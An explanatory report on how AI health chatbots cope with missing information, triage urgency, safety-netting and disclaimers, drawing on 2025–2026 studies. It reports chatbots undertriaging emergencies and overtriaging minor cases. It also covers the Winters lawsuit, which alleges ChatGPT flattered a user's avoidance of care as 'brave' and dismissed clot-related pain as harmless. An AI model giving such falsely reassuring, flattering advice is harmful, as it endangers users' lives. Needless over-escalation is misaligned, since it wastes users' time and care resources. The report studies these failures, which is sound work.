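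The simulations didn't predict which cases people would find hard. Across cases, how often simulated patients named a relevant condition was unrelated to how often real people did, and their results for the level of care were only weakly related. This may be because a language model playing a patient writes complete, orderly messages that another language model handles well.

### What is known about newer models

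All three models are now old. OpenAI told Riddle it had since fixed some of the problems in the version tested. A GP who worked on the experiment argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of triage with newer models suggest the same problems remain, but doesn't name those studies.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes missed warning signs or recommended care that wasn't urgent enough. No patients took part, so these errors don't include any that users would cause by leaving out information.

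*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered adults in the US either an ordinary chatbot or one of two structured agents that helped them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians judged conversations with the structured agents more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's circumstances, and participants who used these agents more often felt prepared. However, feeling prepared doesn't show that they could correctly judge whether they needed an appointment.

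### What assistants gain by asking

The best evidence that asking users questions helps comes from people with real symptoms. Breda and colleagues at Google randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users in the US to one of five versions of a symptom checker. The basic version, Gemini 2.0 Flash with few instructions, let the user lead. The other four interviewed the user. Two of these covered the topics in a standard medical history, and the other two chose their own questions.

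The researchers then checked whether the AI's top five suggestions included a diagnosis the user reported getting from a healthcare provider. The four versions that asked questions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the basic one, and each did significantly better than it. The two that covered standard topics were right 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. So whether the assistant interviews the user probably matters more than exactly which questions it asks.

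One of the four interviewing versions gave a provisional list of diagnoses at every turn while it kept asking questions. It also beat the basic version, so an assistant can give provisional answers before it has finished its questions, which matters when the first message hints at an emergency.

These results show that the AI's list improved, but not whether users understood it or did the right thing, which is where most of the loss occurred in Bean and colleagues' experiment. The results also can't show how well interviews work for people who give up early, because only 13,917 of the roughly 40,000 people who enrolled finished a conversation.

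Ordinary chatbots have often failed to ask for missing facts. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that 90% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's first replies to people's health concerns contained no question. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes this failure to training, which teaches a model to continue the text it has rather than identify missing information. That may be the cause, but developers can change the behavior. Sayres and colleagues trained a version of the same model that asked questions in 96% of conversations.

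The 130 people who tried both versions on their own health questions found the trained one more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use in future. In an earlier round of interviews, eight of ten people preferred an assistant that asked questions for four turns before answering.

Where a question appears affects whether people answer it. In another round, the assistant put its questions inside or after long answers, and only one of ten people answered any of them directly. Some didn't notice them, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". An assistant that needs a fact should ask for it in a short message or clearly apart from the answer. It should also ask one thing at a time, because people find double questions harder to answer.

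### Why questions can make users less careful

Answering questions can also make people trust the reply too much. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people making everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. Half answered two multiple-choice questions before each recommendation, and the other half got it straight away. Two of every three recommendations broke one of the requirements on the participant's screen. For example, one was for a smart lock that would take two weeks to arrive, although the participant needed it within one.

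| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the reply | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. But their acceptance of correct and faulty replies rose by similar amounts, so the questions didn't help them tell the two apart. They were also more likely to accept an error on a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than one on a topic it hadn't (43%). Someone who tells the assistant they want to install the lock themselves, and sees that it has taken this into account, may feel that the installation is settled and not check the delivery date.

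Zheng and colleagues fixed the number of errors in advance, but in real use, asking questions should improve the answers. At their acceptance rates, questions would have to remove more than a quarter of the faulty replies for users to accept fewer of them (39 ÷ 52 = 0.75). The interviews in Breda and colleagues' study probably removed more than that. If the 27.6% increase they report is relative, the AI's list missed the diagnosis in about 41% of cases without an interview and 25% with one. The comparison is rough, because people may check medical advice about a lump more carefully than advice about a lock.

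A developer can reduce the danger by having the assistant recheck its answer on the topics it asked about. The assistant should also list the facts it relied on and any assumptions, such as "I've assumed you don't take blood thinners". The user can then correct a wrong assumption without rereading the whole reply.

### One message and three replies

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) counts a reply as appropriate if it acknowledges the missing information, expresses uncertainty or asks a question, and as unsafe if it answers confidently as though nothing were missing. This is a reasonable way to catch the worst replies, but those that pass can differ greatly in how much they help the user.

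Suppose someone writes, "I've had a terrible headache since this afternoon. What can I take?" They haven't said how it started, whether they have other symptoms or what medicines they use.

An assistant that asks first might reply, "Did it come on suddenly, within a minute or so, or build up gradually?" This is easy to answer, and the answer could change the advice completely. But a user who goes to bed without replying gets no advice. The question also doesn't cover other danger signs, such as a fever.

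A conditional answer could be: "If the headache came on suddenly and was at its worst within a minute or so, or if you have a fever, a stiff neck, confusion, weakness or trouble speaking, call an ambulance now. If it built up gradually and you have none of these, you can take paracetamol as the packet directs, unless you've been told to avoid it or have already taken something that contains it." The user can act on this immediately and learns which symptoms need emergency care.

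An assistant that states its limits and refers the user might reply, "I can't examine you, so I can't rule out a serious cause. Please see a doctor." This is true, but someone with a brain bleed could reasonably read it as advice to book an appointment for next week.

The best reply to this message combines conditional advice with a question. It gives the ambulance advice first, then asks, "If none of that applies, which other medicines do you take?" The user gets the warning even if they never reply, and their answer lets the assistant check for interactions before recommending a painkiller.

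Conditional advice works best when a delay could be dangerous and users can check the condition themselves. It becomes unwieldy when several facts interact. Three yes-or-no facts give eight combinations, which are too many to read comfortably, whereas the assistant could ask three short questions and give a single answer. Users may also not know whether a condition applies to them. Many people with early kidney disease don't know they have it, so "if your kidneys are healthy" may falsely reassure them.

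None of these studies compared conditional advice with questions, so the case for conditional advice rests mostly on reasoning. The control group in Bean and colleagues' study gives some reason to doubt it. Many controls used the National Health Service's website, which often gives conditional advice, yet the group chose the right level of care no more often than chatbot users did. They may never have reached the right page, since they first had to guess what was wrong. An assistant that has read the user's message can at least choose the conditions that apply to it.

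A question is worth asking only if some plausible answer would change the advice. Someone with crushing chest pain that spreads to the arm needs an ambulance whether or not they smoke, so asking about smoking wastes time.

### How to word a limit

The assistant should refer the user to someone else when finding the missing fact requires an examination or a test. It should name what it can't find out, explain why that matters and say who can find out and how soon to see them, because "I'm not a doctor" alone doesn't tell the user what to do. For example, it could tell someone who has found a breast lump, "I can't feel whether the lump is hard or fixed in place, and even an examination may not settle what it is. Book an appointment with your doctor this week, even if it doesn't hurt."

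An assistant should also distinguish what it cannot know from what the user hasn't mentioned. "I can't know whether this is safe with your other medicines" sounds final, but the user may be able to read the names off the boxes. Asking "Which other medicines do you take?" may get the missing information.

Any limit an assistant states must also be true of that assistant. If it accepts photos, it shouldn't write "I can't see the rash". It could ask for a picture and explain that the picture won't show whether the rash fades when someone presses a glass against it. The user can test that at home. If the rash doesn't fade and the person is feverish or seems very ill, they need emergency care straight away.

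## Recognising danger and saying how urgently to act

An assistant can rarely be certain that a user is in danger, and if it waited for certainty it would warn too late. But most headaches are harmless, so warning about every one would teach people to ignore its warnings. It needs a rule for how likely a danger has to be before it warns the user, and it has to match the urgency of its advice to the danger.

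### When a warning is worth giving

Suppose a warning saves B when the user is in danger and costs C when they aren't. B is the harm the user avoids by getting help sooner. C covers the wasted trip, the bill and the worry. Other patients also bear part of C, because needless visits make emergency departments more crowded, as *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* points out. If the probability of danger is p, a warning gains pB on average and costs (1 − p)C. The gain is larger than the cost when

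p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the assistant should warn whenever the probability is above 1%. If it is only four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. So a 2% chance of a stroke justifies a warning, but a 2% chance that a sore ankle needs an X-ray probably doesn't.

Each step up in urgency has its own threshold. An ambulance costs more than a same-day appointment and helps only if the hours it saves matter. An assistant can therefore reasonably tell someone with a 3% chance of a blood clot to get examined today without telling them to call an ambulance.

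A warning also has to change what people do. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes a study in which 53% of people an AI tool classed as emergencies made no emergency visit within 48 hours. Some of them may have been right to stay away. If people ignore true and false warnings equally often, B and C shrink together and the threshold hardly changes, but the warnings do less good.

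Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users are in danger, and an assistant warns 90% of them and 10% of everyone else. It gives 90 true warnings and 990 false ones, and misses 10 people in danger. Only one warning in 12 is right. With 11 false alarms for each true warning, this is still better than never warning anyone if the benefit of a true warning (B) is more than 11 times the harm of a false one (C).

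Finding the last few people in danger produces many more false alarms per person found. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold so that the assistant detects 97% of the dangers but raises a false alarm for 30% of the other users. The assistant then finds seven more people in danger and raises 1,980 more false alarms, or about 283 for each extra person found. That may be worth it for a heart attack, but not for most other conditions.

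Test scores can hide this problem because tests usually contain a much higher share of emergencies than real life does. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of care 89% of the time, but half of the 50 cases needed an emergency department, so a chatbot that sent everyone there would have scored 50%. The same chatbot would be right for 1% of the 10,000 users above.

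### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known test of whether a chatbot misses emergencies. The study began two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. The researchers looked for undertriage, which means recommending less urgent care than a case needs, and overtriage, which means recommending more.

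The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They gave ChatGPT Health each of the 60 texts in 16 variants, changing the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether someone had wrongly reassured or alarmed them. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of care each time, which produced 960 responses. Three physicians had set the right answers beforehand. The table covers the half of the texts that had a single right answer.

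| Right level of care | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of the emergencies, and more urgent care than needed in 65% of the cases that people could have managed at home. For the home cases, it mostly recommended a scheduled appointment and never an emergency department.

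The 52% figure is fragile because it comes from 64 responses to only four texts, which describe two patients. One has a dangerous asthma attack, and the other has diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The asthma case accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The patient was still wheezing after using his rescue inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health described his slightly raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but treated his "still speaking in full sentences" as reassuring.

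ChatGPT Health made all five of its ketoacidosis errors in the version with blood results. When the patient described only his symptoms, it sent him to the emergency department in all 16 variants. Some of its explanations for the errors mention his normal potassium and creatinine, so a few reassuring numbers may have led it to give too little weight to the dangerous ones.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. None of its 128 responses undertriaged the case. It seems to do well when the symptoms themselves identify an emergency, and worse when the danger depends on how the illness is likely to progress.

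Test results had the opposite effect on minor cases. ChatGPT Health overtriaged 34% of them when the text included test results and 95% when it didn't. Most people who ask about a sore throat have no test results to include, so the rate for them is probably closer to 95%.

In borderline cases, where two levels of care were acceptable, remarks from other people, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. But nearly all of the changed recommendations were still acceptable, and only about half of all the changes were towards less urgent care.

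### The same cases in four formats

Ramaswamy and colleagues instructed ChatGPT Health to pick a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, ask no questions and state its confidence. Real users don't write prompts like that. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much these instructions affect the result. They gave one variant of each of the 60 texts to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats.

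The first format was the original prompt. The second kept the description of the case but dropped the rules, so the model answered in its own words. The third reworded the case as a patient might put it, with the same facts, and again let the model answer freely. The fourth used the patient's wording but required a single-letter answer.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all cases | Emergencies undertriaged |
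|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original rules | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

The last column covers the same four emergency texts throughout. The researchers read the replies to see why the figure rose to 50%. When the patient with ketoacidosis described only symptoms, the models typically wrote that it looked like ketoacidosis and that he should check his glucose and ketones now and see someone today. They told him to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check them. The scale has no level for "today". Two language models converted each reply into a letter based on its main recommendation, and often chose "within 24–48 hours". Every undertriaged free-text reply in the patient's wording got that label. When the models had to answer the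 same message with a letter, they chose the emergency department for this patient all 12 times.

A patient who couldn't test his ketones would go to the emergency department after either reply. So for him the free text was probably as safe as the letter, although it scored much worse.

Having to pick a letter can also make models look worse. In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models on their own version of the asthma case. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. Both recommended it in all 25 when they used their own words. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. Since the effect can go either way, nobody can correct an old result by adding or subtracting a few points.

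The reply makes it hard to treat 52% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. It doesn't overturn the result for ChatGPT Health itself, which wasn't available where Fraile Navarro and colleagues work. They suggest comparing their figures with ChatGPT Health's answers to the four texts in the variant they used, where it undertriaged only one. But that comparison makes ChatGPT Health look too good. On the asthma text without test results, it chose "within 24–48 hours" in 15 of the 16 variants, and the only exception was the variant they used.

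The other models also did poorly on that asthma text in every format, choosing the emergency department in only 4 of 12 attempts with the original prompt and 2 of 12 with the patient's wording and a letter. Either the models are making the same mistake or the official answer is too strict. A clinician who checked a sample of replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought less urgent care was acceptable, while Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay. The threshold favours the stricter answer because an asthma attack that four doses haven't stopped can get much worse within hours. A day or two is therefore too long to wait, even if an ambulance turns out to be unnecessary.

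Neither team let the models ask a question and get an answer. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' free-text test, which used the patient's wording, 60% of replies made the urgency depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked a direct question. The researchers who ran that test want future ones to include scripted answers from the patient, so that a model's first reply doesn't have to count as its final advice.

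### Crisis banners

For users who mention suicide, ChatGPT Health can show a banner that reads "Help is available" and links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the US. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with a message from a 27-year-old patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, and the banner appeared in all 16 variants. When they added normal blood results to the message, the banner appeared in none of the 16, though such results have no bearing on how likely someone is to take an overdose.

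They then wrote five more scenarios about suicidal thoughts, making seven. Each had a version with test results and one without, and the banner appeared for 4 of these 14 texts. In three scenarios the patient was actively suicidal and had a method in mind, and the banner appeared for only one of those six texts. It appeared more reliably for a patient who hadn't thought about a method, even though having one in mind usually makes the danger greater.

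In both versions, ChatGPT Health's reply did tell the 27-year-old to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, but someone thinking about an overdose may need a phone number tonight. The dispute about letters and free text doesn't affect this finding, because the banner is part of the ChatGPT Health product, whereas Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the underlying models. OpenAI may have changed the banner since January.

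The written part of a crisis reply can also be incomplete. *Large language models for late-life depression* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant Doubao on cases involving older people. ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of the 30 cases that called for one, Gemini in 8 and Doubao in 4. A banner that appears reliably would at least show a phone number above an incomplete reply.

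### Psychiatric emergencies and stated confidence

A much larger test found fewer missed emergencies and far more overtriage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested each chatbot on 112 psychiatric cases, split evenly between four levels of urgency. The chatbots undertriaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending assessment within 24–48 hours instead of immediately. The errors clustered in particular cases and chatbots, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16%.

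In many of these 23 responses, the chatbot recognised that the person was getting much worse or could no longer protect themselves, but justified waiting on the grounds that the person wasn't actively suicidal or violent. ChatGPT Health had reasoned similarly about the man with asthma, treating the absence of one well-known warning sign as evidence that he was safe.

All 23 errors came with high stated confidence, but so did 95.6% of all the chatbots' answers. Even if confidence had nothing to do with being right, about 22 of the 23 errors would have carried a high rating, so this result is little evidence that the chatbots were especially overconfident when wrong. A developer can't use these ratings to catch missed emergencies, and a user who asks "are you sure?" would learn very little.

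Of the 786 errors at all levels, 763 were overtriage. The chatbots did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, getting only 20% right and rating the rest as too urgent. Clinicians agreed less with each other about the middle levels, so some of these errors may be matters of opinion.

Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overtriage more, as one would expect if they set different thresholds. Further analysis supports this explanation, because the chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. When Weilnhammer and colleagues applied a fixed rule to correct each chatbot's urgency levels, accuracy improved and the chatbots missed no additional emergencies. Developers might therefore fix much of the overtriage by moving thresholds, without teaching the model more psychiatry. But the researchers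 tested the rule only on reworded versions of the same cases, so it may not work as well on new ones.

The cases were easier than real conversations in one respect, because each message included every fact needed for the decision. A language model wrote the messages, and their median length was 564 words. People in a crisis rarely write that much, and the participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment left out important facts even when they had them on the screen. Microsoft, which sells its own health assistant, employs two of the researchers and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

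Even so, ChatGPT Health did best on the middle levels of urgency and missed about half of the emergencies, whereas these chatbots did best on emergencies and worst on cases that could wait up to a week. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that the medical assistant OpenEvidence, tested on the same cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues used, rated 12.5% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. The results depend on the product as well as the cases, so a figure for one assistant is a poor guide to another.

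### Warning signs and safety-netting

An illness can change within an hour, even if the first recommendation was right. Doctors therefore practise safety-netting, which means telling patients which changes should make them seek help, and how soon. "See a doctor if it gets worse" is weak safety-netting because a patient may not know what "worse" looks like or whether they can wait a few days for an appointment.

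The breathing study mentioned earlier, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, measured this in July 2026. It put each of 150 questions that patients might ask to three chatbots twice. A third of the questions described emergencies. Respiratory physicians counted safety-netting as complete only if the reply named the symptoms to watch for, how urgently to act on them, and how far the user could safely treat themselves. They did not let a general disclaimer make up for unsafe advice.

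| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named every essential warning sign (50 emergencies) | 88% | 78% | 68% |
| Undertriaged (50 emergencies) | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Complete safety-netting (100 questions that needed it) | 88% | 79% | 70% |
| Both answers would lead to the same action (150 questions) | 94% | 89% | 85% |

GPT-5.5 did best on every measure, but it still left out part of the safety-netting in about one reply in eight. It undertriaged four of only 50 emergencies (8%). Its replies were the longest, with a median of 182 words compared with 139 for Grok. The extra length may have left room for the warning signs, but the study can't show that.

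The three chatbots overtriaged only 5–7% of the questions, far less than the chatbots in the psychiatric test did. This may be partly because the physicians accepted a range of answers for many questions, and because people asked about inhalers and lung scans as well as new symptoms.

For 2 of the 150 questions with GPT-5.5, 5 with Gemini and 8 with Grok, the two answers to the same question were far apart in urgency, for example emergency care in one and care at home in the other (last row of the table). This matters because a user sees only one answer.

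### The Winters lawsuit

In all of these tests, the chatbot saw one message and gave one reply. A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 22 July 2026 concerns advice that built up over months. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting medical help before a pulmonary embolism (blood clots blocking the lungs) nearly killed him. The details below come from the *Winters Complaint* (2026), which Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed for him, and no court has ruled on it.

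Winters began using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, in June 2024. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, the reply included guidance on when to seek medical attention and advice to consult a healthcare provider. The complaint alleges that such reminders became rarer and eventually disappeared as his conversations grew longer and more personal.

In June 2025 he had several severe dizzy spells, one of them during a sermon. Emergency staff examined him after that one and thought he was stable. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control things like blood pressure, and encouraged him to rest in a recliner. It allegedly also told him his condition wouldn't count as serious until he had 8 to 10 more episodes. When he mentioned that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly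 brave".

On 13 July, hours before the embolism, Winters asked ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin. It allegedly replied that this was "very likely another minor piece of the long story" and "not something dangerous". Doctors found large clots in both lungs. Tech Justice Law reports that they attributed the embolism to his immobility and thought earlier, smaller clots might have caused the dizziness. One doctor wrote in his notes that he didn't believe Winters had dysautonomia.

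In CBS News's *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should rely on it in place of medical care. He argued that blaming chatbots alone for such mishaps is misguided and could keep people from useful tools. Winters wants damages and a court order blocking ChatGPT Health until someone has evaluated its safety. OpenAI launched Health in ChatGPT the day after he sued, according to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block it* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* reports that the company has since retired GPT-4o.

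A complaint quotes the exchanges that help the person suing, and it can't establish that Winters would have gone to hospital without ChatGPT. The emergency staff who examined him in June didn't send him there either. But if the quoted replies are accurate, the last one was a serious mistake given the facts ChatGPT already had. Sitting still for weeks makes a clot more likely, and a clot in a leg vein can cause groin pain. A stranger reading both facts in one message might have thought of a clot. In a long conversation, ChatGPT seems to have treated the new pain as one more symptom of the diagnosis it had already given.

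The alleged advice about 8 to 10 more episodes did the opposite of safety-netting, because it gave him a reason to ignore the next few warning signs. An assistant should instead use the whole history to reassess the danger whenever a new symptom appears, and treat its earlier diagnosis as possibly wrong.

### Drafting an urgent message

Suppose a user writes, "I've been stuck in my recliner for five weeks with dizzy spells, and today my groin is tender. Should I go to hospital?" A good reply might be:

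"Yes. Go to an emergency department today, even if the pain eases. After weeks of sitting still, new pain in the groin can come from a blood clot in a leg vein, and a clot can travel to the lungs and kill. Call 911 straight away if you get short of breath, have chest pain, faint or cough up blood. If the doctors rule out a clot, ask them what else could be causing the pain and the dizziness."

The action comes first, with a time, so a frightened person who reads only the first line still knows what to do. The assistant doesn't hedge the action because, although it is unsure whether the user has a clot, it has no real doubt that someone needs to check. It expresses its uncertainty in the reason, where "can come from" leaves the diagnosis open. "I'm not sure, but you may want to consider seeking care" would make the need to act sound uncertain too.

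Giving a reason based on facts the user provided makes the message harder to dismiss as a standard warning. It also lets the user correct a mistake.

The rest of the message explains what would change the advice. If the user develops more urgent symptoms, they should call an ambulance, and the message must give the right number for their country. The advice becomes less urgent only after doctors have ruled out a clot, even if the user feels better, because the pain can ease while the clot is still there. People who don't want to go to hospital will look for a reason not to, so the message shouldn't say they can wait if it feels better.

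Most people who follow such advice will be fine. If 3% of those who send this message have a clot, 97 out of 100 will go and learn that they don't. The assistant could prepare them by adding, "Most people with this kind of pain don't have a clot, but you can't tell without a proper examination." Batteux and colleagues found that trust in officials fell less after disappointing news if the officials had been open about their uncertainty, so the extra sentence might help people believe the next warning. It might also persuade a few to stay at home, and nobody seems to have tested which effect is larger.

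## Disclaimers and warning labels

A company can write a disclaimer once and apply it to every conversation, whereas the draft message about groin pain suits one person on one day. Companies put disclaimers in their terms of service, display them around the chat window or train the model to add sentences like "I'm not a doctor" to its replies.

### A notice and a warning about the same painkiller

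*Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) describes an experiment that used a question and answer from an earlier study of Siri, Alexa and Google Home. Someone who has asthma and takes a blood thinner asks a voice assistant what to take for a headache. The assistant suggests aspirin and ibuprofen-type painkillers, which could make that person bleed dangerously. In half of the trials, the assistant added that its information "is not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor".

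A general disclaimer is true whether the advice is good or bad. A hazard warning lets the user know what to avoid and why, for example, "Don't take ibuprofen or aspirin with a blood thinner unless your doctor has agreed to it, because together they can cause serious bleeding."

A fixed notice has one advantage over a warning the assistant writes itself, which is that it appears even when the model is confidently wrong. An assistant can warn only about dangers it has recognised, and if it had recognised that its advice was dangerous, it would presumably have given different advice.

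A disclaimer that appears on every answer doesn't help users tell wrong answers from right ones. If 30 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a user who follows the disclaimer's advice to check has to check all 1,000 to catch the 30 mistakes. Disclaimers on only some answers could narrow the search, provided they appeared more often on the dangerous ones. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found, across ten invented cases, almost no relationship between how often DeepSeek R1's answers to a case included a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

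### The decline of "I'm not a doctor"

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, asking each question three times. The questions came from popular internet searches about symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. The share of answers with disclaimers fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models.

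The first figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is weak evidence about the industry in 2022. The averages also combine very different rates. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. By 2025 all four models had low rates: 2.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 1.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 0% for both GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

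Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model isn't a medical professional or isn't qualified to give medical advice, not advice such as "I suggest you consult your physician". A reply that told someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, but included no such statement, therefore counted as having no disclaimer. So the decline in disclaimers doesn't show that models stopped sending people to doctors. The researchers also used the models through the developer interface, so they couldn't count notices that an app displays outside the reply.

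For medical images, the study reports that the share of responses with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit the study's own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which included disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. The equally weighted average across the four 2025 models is about 10%. The figure for text questions does match the individual models' rates.

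Sharma and colleagues want developers to include a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapt it to the seriousness of the question. They argue that people may mistake a fluent, authoritative answer for one that a clinician has approved, and that even a very accurate model can't replace professional advice. They are also worried that models that read images more accurately included fewer disclaimers. But newer models tend to be more accurate and to disclaim less, so this correlation may only reflect the models' age. Warnings should also become less frequent as models make fewer errors.

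The proposal to adapt disclaimers to the level of danger is more promising, because it would make them more like hazard warnings. The old disclaimers matched danger poorly. Across all years, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about medicines.

### Newer counts

The largest recent count of disclaimers, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), covers 35,055 answers from 41 models on mental health. Each of the 19 cases put to the models had three versions, written from the point of view of a clinician, a relative and the person concerned. A statement that the model was an AI, not a doctor or not qualified appeared in 11% of the answers, and advice to consult a professional appeared in 85%. The 85% figure may be too high. In a sample of the answers, human reviewers found such advice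 in 74%, while the language model that did the counting found it in 85%.

The table shows selected models' answers to people describing their own problems.

| Model | Advised seeing a professional | Said it wasn't a doctor or wasn't qualified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
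| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |

Disclaimers have nearly vanished from some companies' models but not from others', and Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern across model generations. They tested different models from the earlier count and asked only about mental health, which drew more disclaimers than most topics in that count, so their 11% doesn't show that disclaimers have become more common again since 2025.

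*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim et al., 2026) tested four models on 227 questions that real patients had sent to online doctors. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a professional, either outright or if the symptoms got worse. The advice became more urgent as the cases did, which is useful, but GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 also told most patients with minor problems to see someone. When nearly every reply includes "see a doctor", the phrase becomes a kind of disclaimer, and patients can learn about their own case only from the stated urgency.

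Disclaimer rates vary even more for answers about images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy. Sharma and colleagues found none in answers about mammograms from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of back pain, 82.8% of answers to written questions had a disclaimer, compared with 28% of answers about images. A single percentage for "AI chatbots" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked and what counted as a disclaimer.

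### Whether disclaimers change decisions

The best evidence for disclaimers comes from Bickmore and colleagues' blood thinner experiment, in which 32 people each read four medication questions aloud to simulated assistants that always gave harmful advice. A one-sentence disclaimer had a large effect. People said they would contact a health professional in 19 of 64 trials with the disclaimer, compared with 4 of 64 without it.

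Still, people said they would follow the harmful advice in 54 of the 128 trials. The researchers report that this choice depended on how accurately the assistant had repeated the question, but they report no effect of the disclaimer. People accepted the advice 33 times after an accurate repetition and 21 times after a garbled one. So an assistant that correctly repeats "you are taking a blood thinner" can make dangerous advice more convincing. These were stated intentions about someone else's illness, and people may find it easier to say they would call a doctor than to do it.

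*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a larger experiment that gave 400 people two difficult tasks: answering logic questions from a law school entrance exam, and guessing how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong, and then answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem.

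The researchers divided the rate at which people followed helpful advice by the rate at which they followed unhelpful advice. A ratio of 1 means people can't tell the two apart. On the logic questions, the disclaimer raised this ratio significantly, while highlighting uncertain words or leaving out the final answer did not. On the jar questions, none of the three helped people tell helpful advice from unhelpful advice. But the disclaimer didn't significantly improve the share of logic questions that people finally got right.

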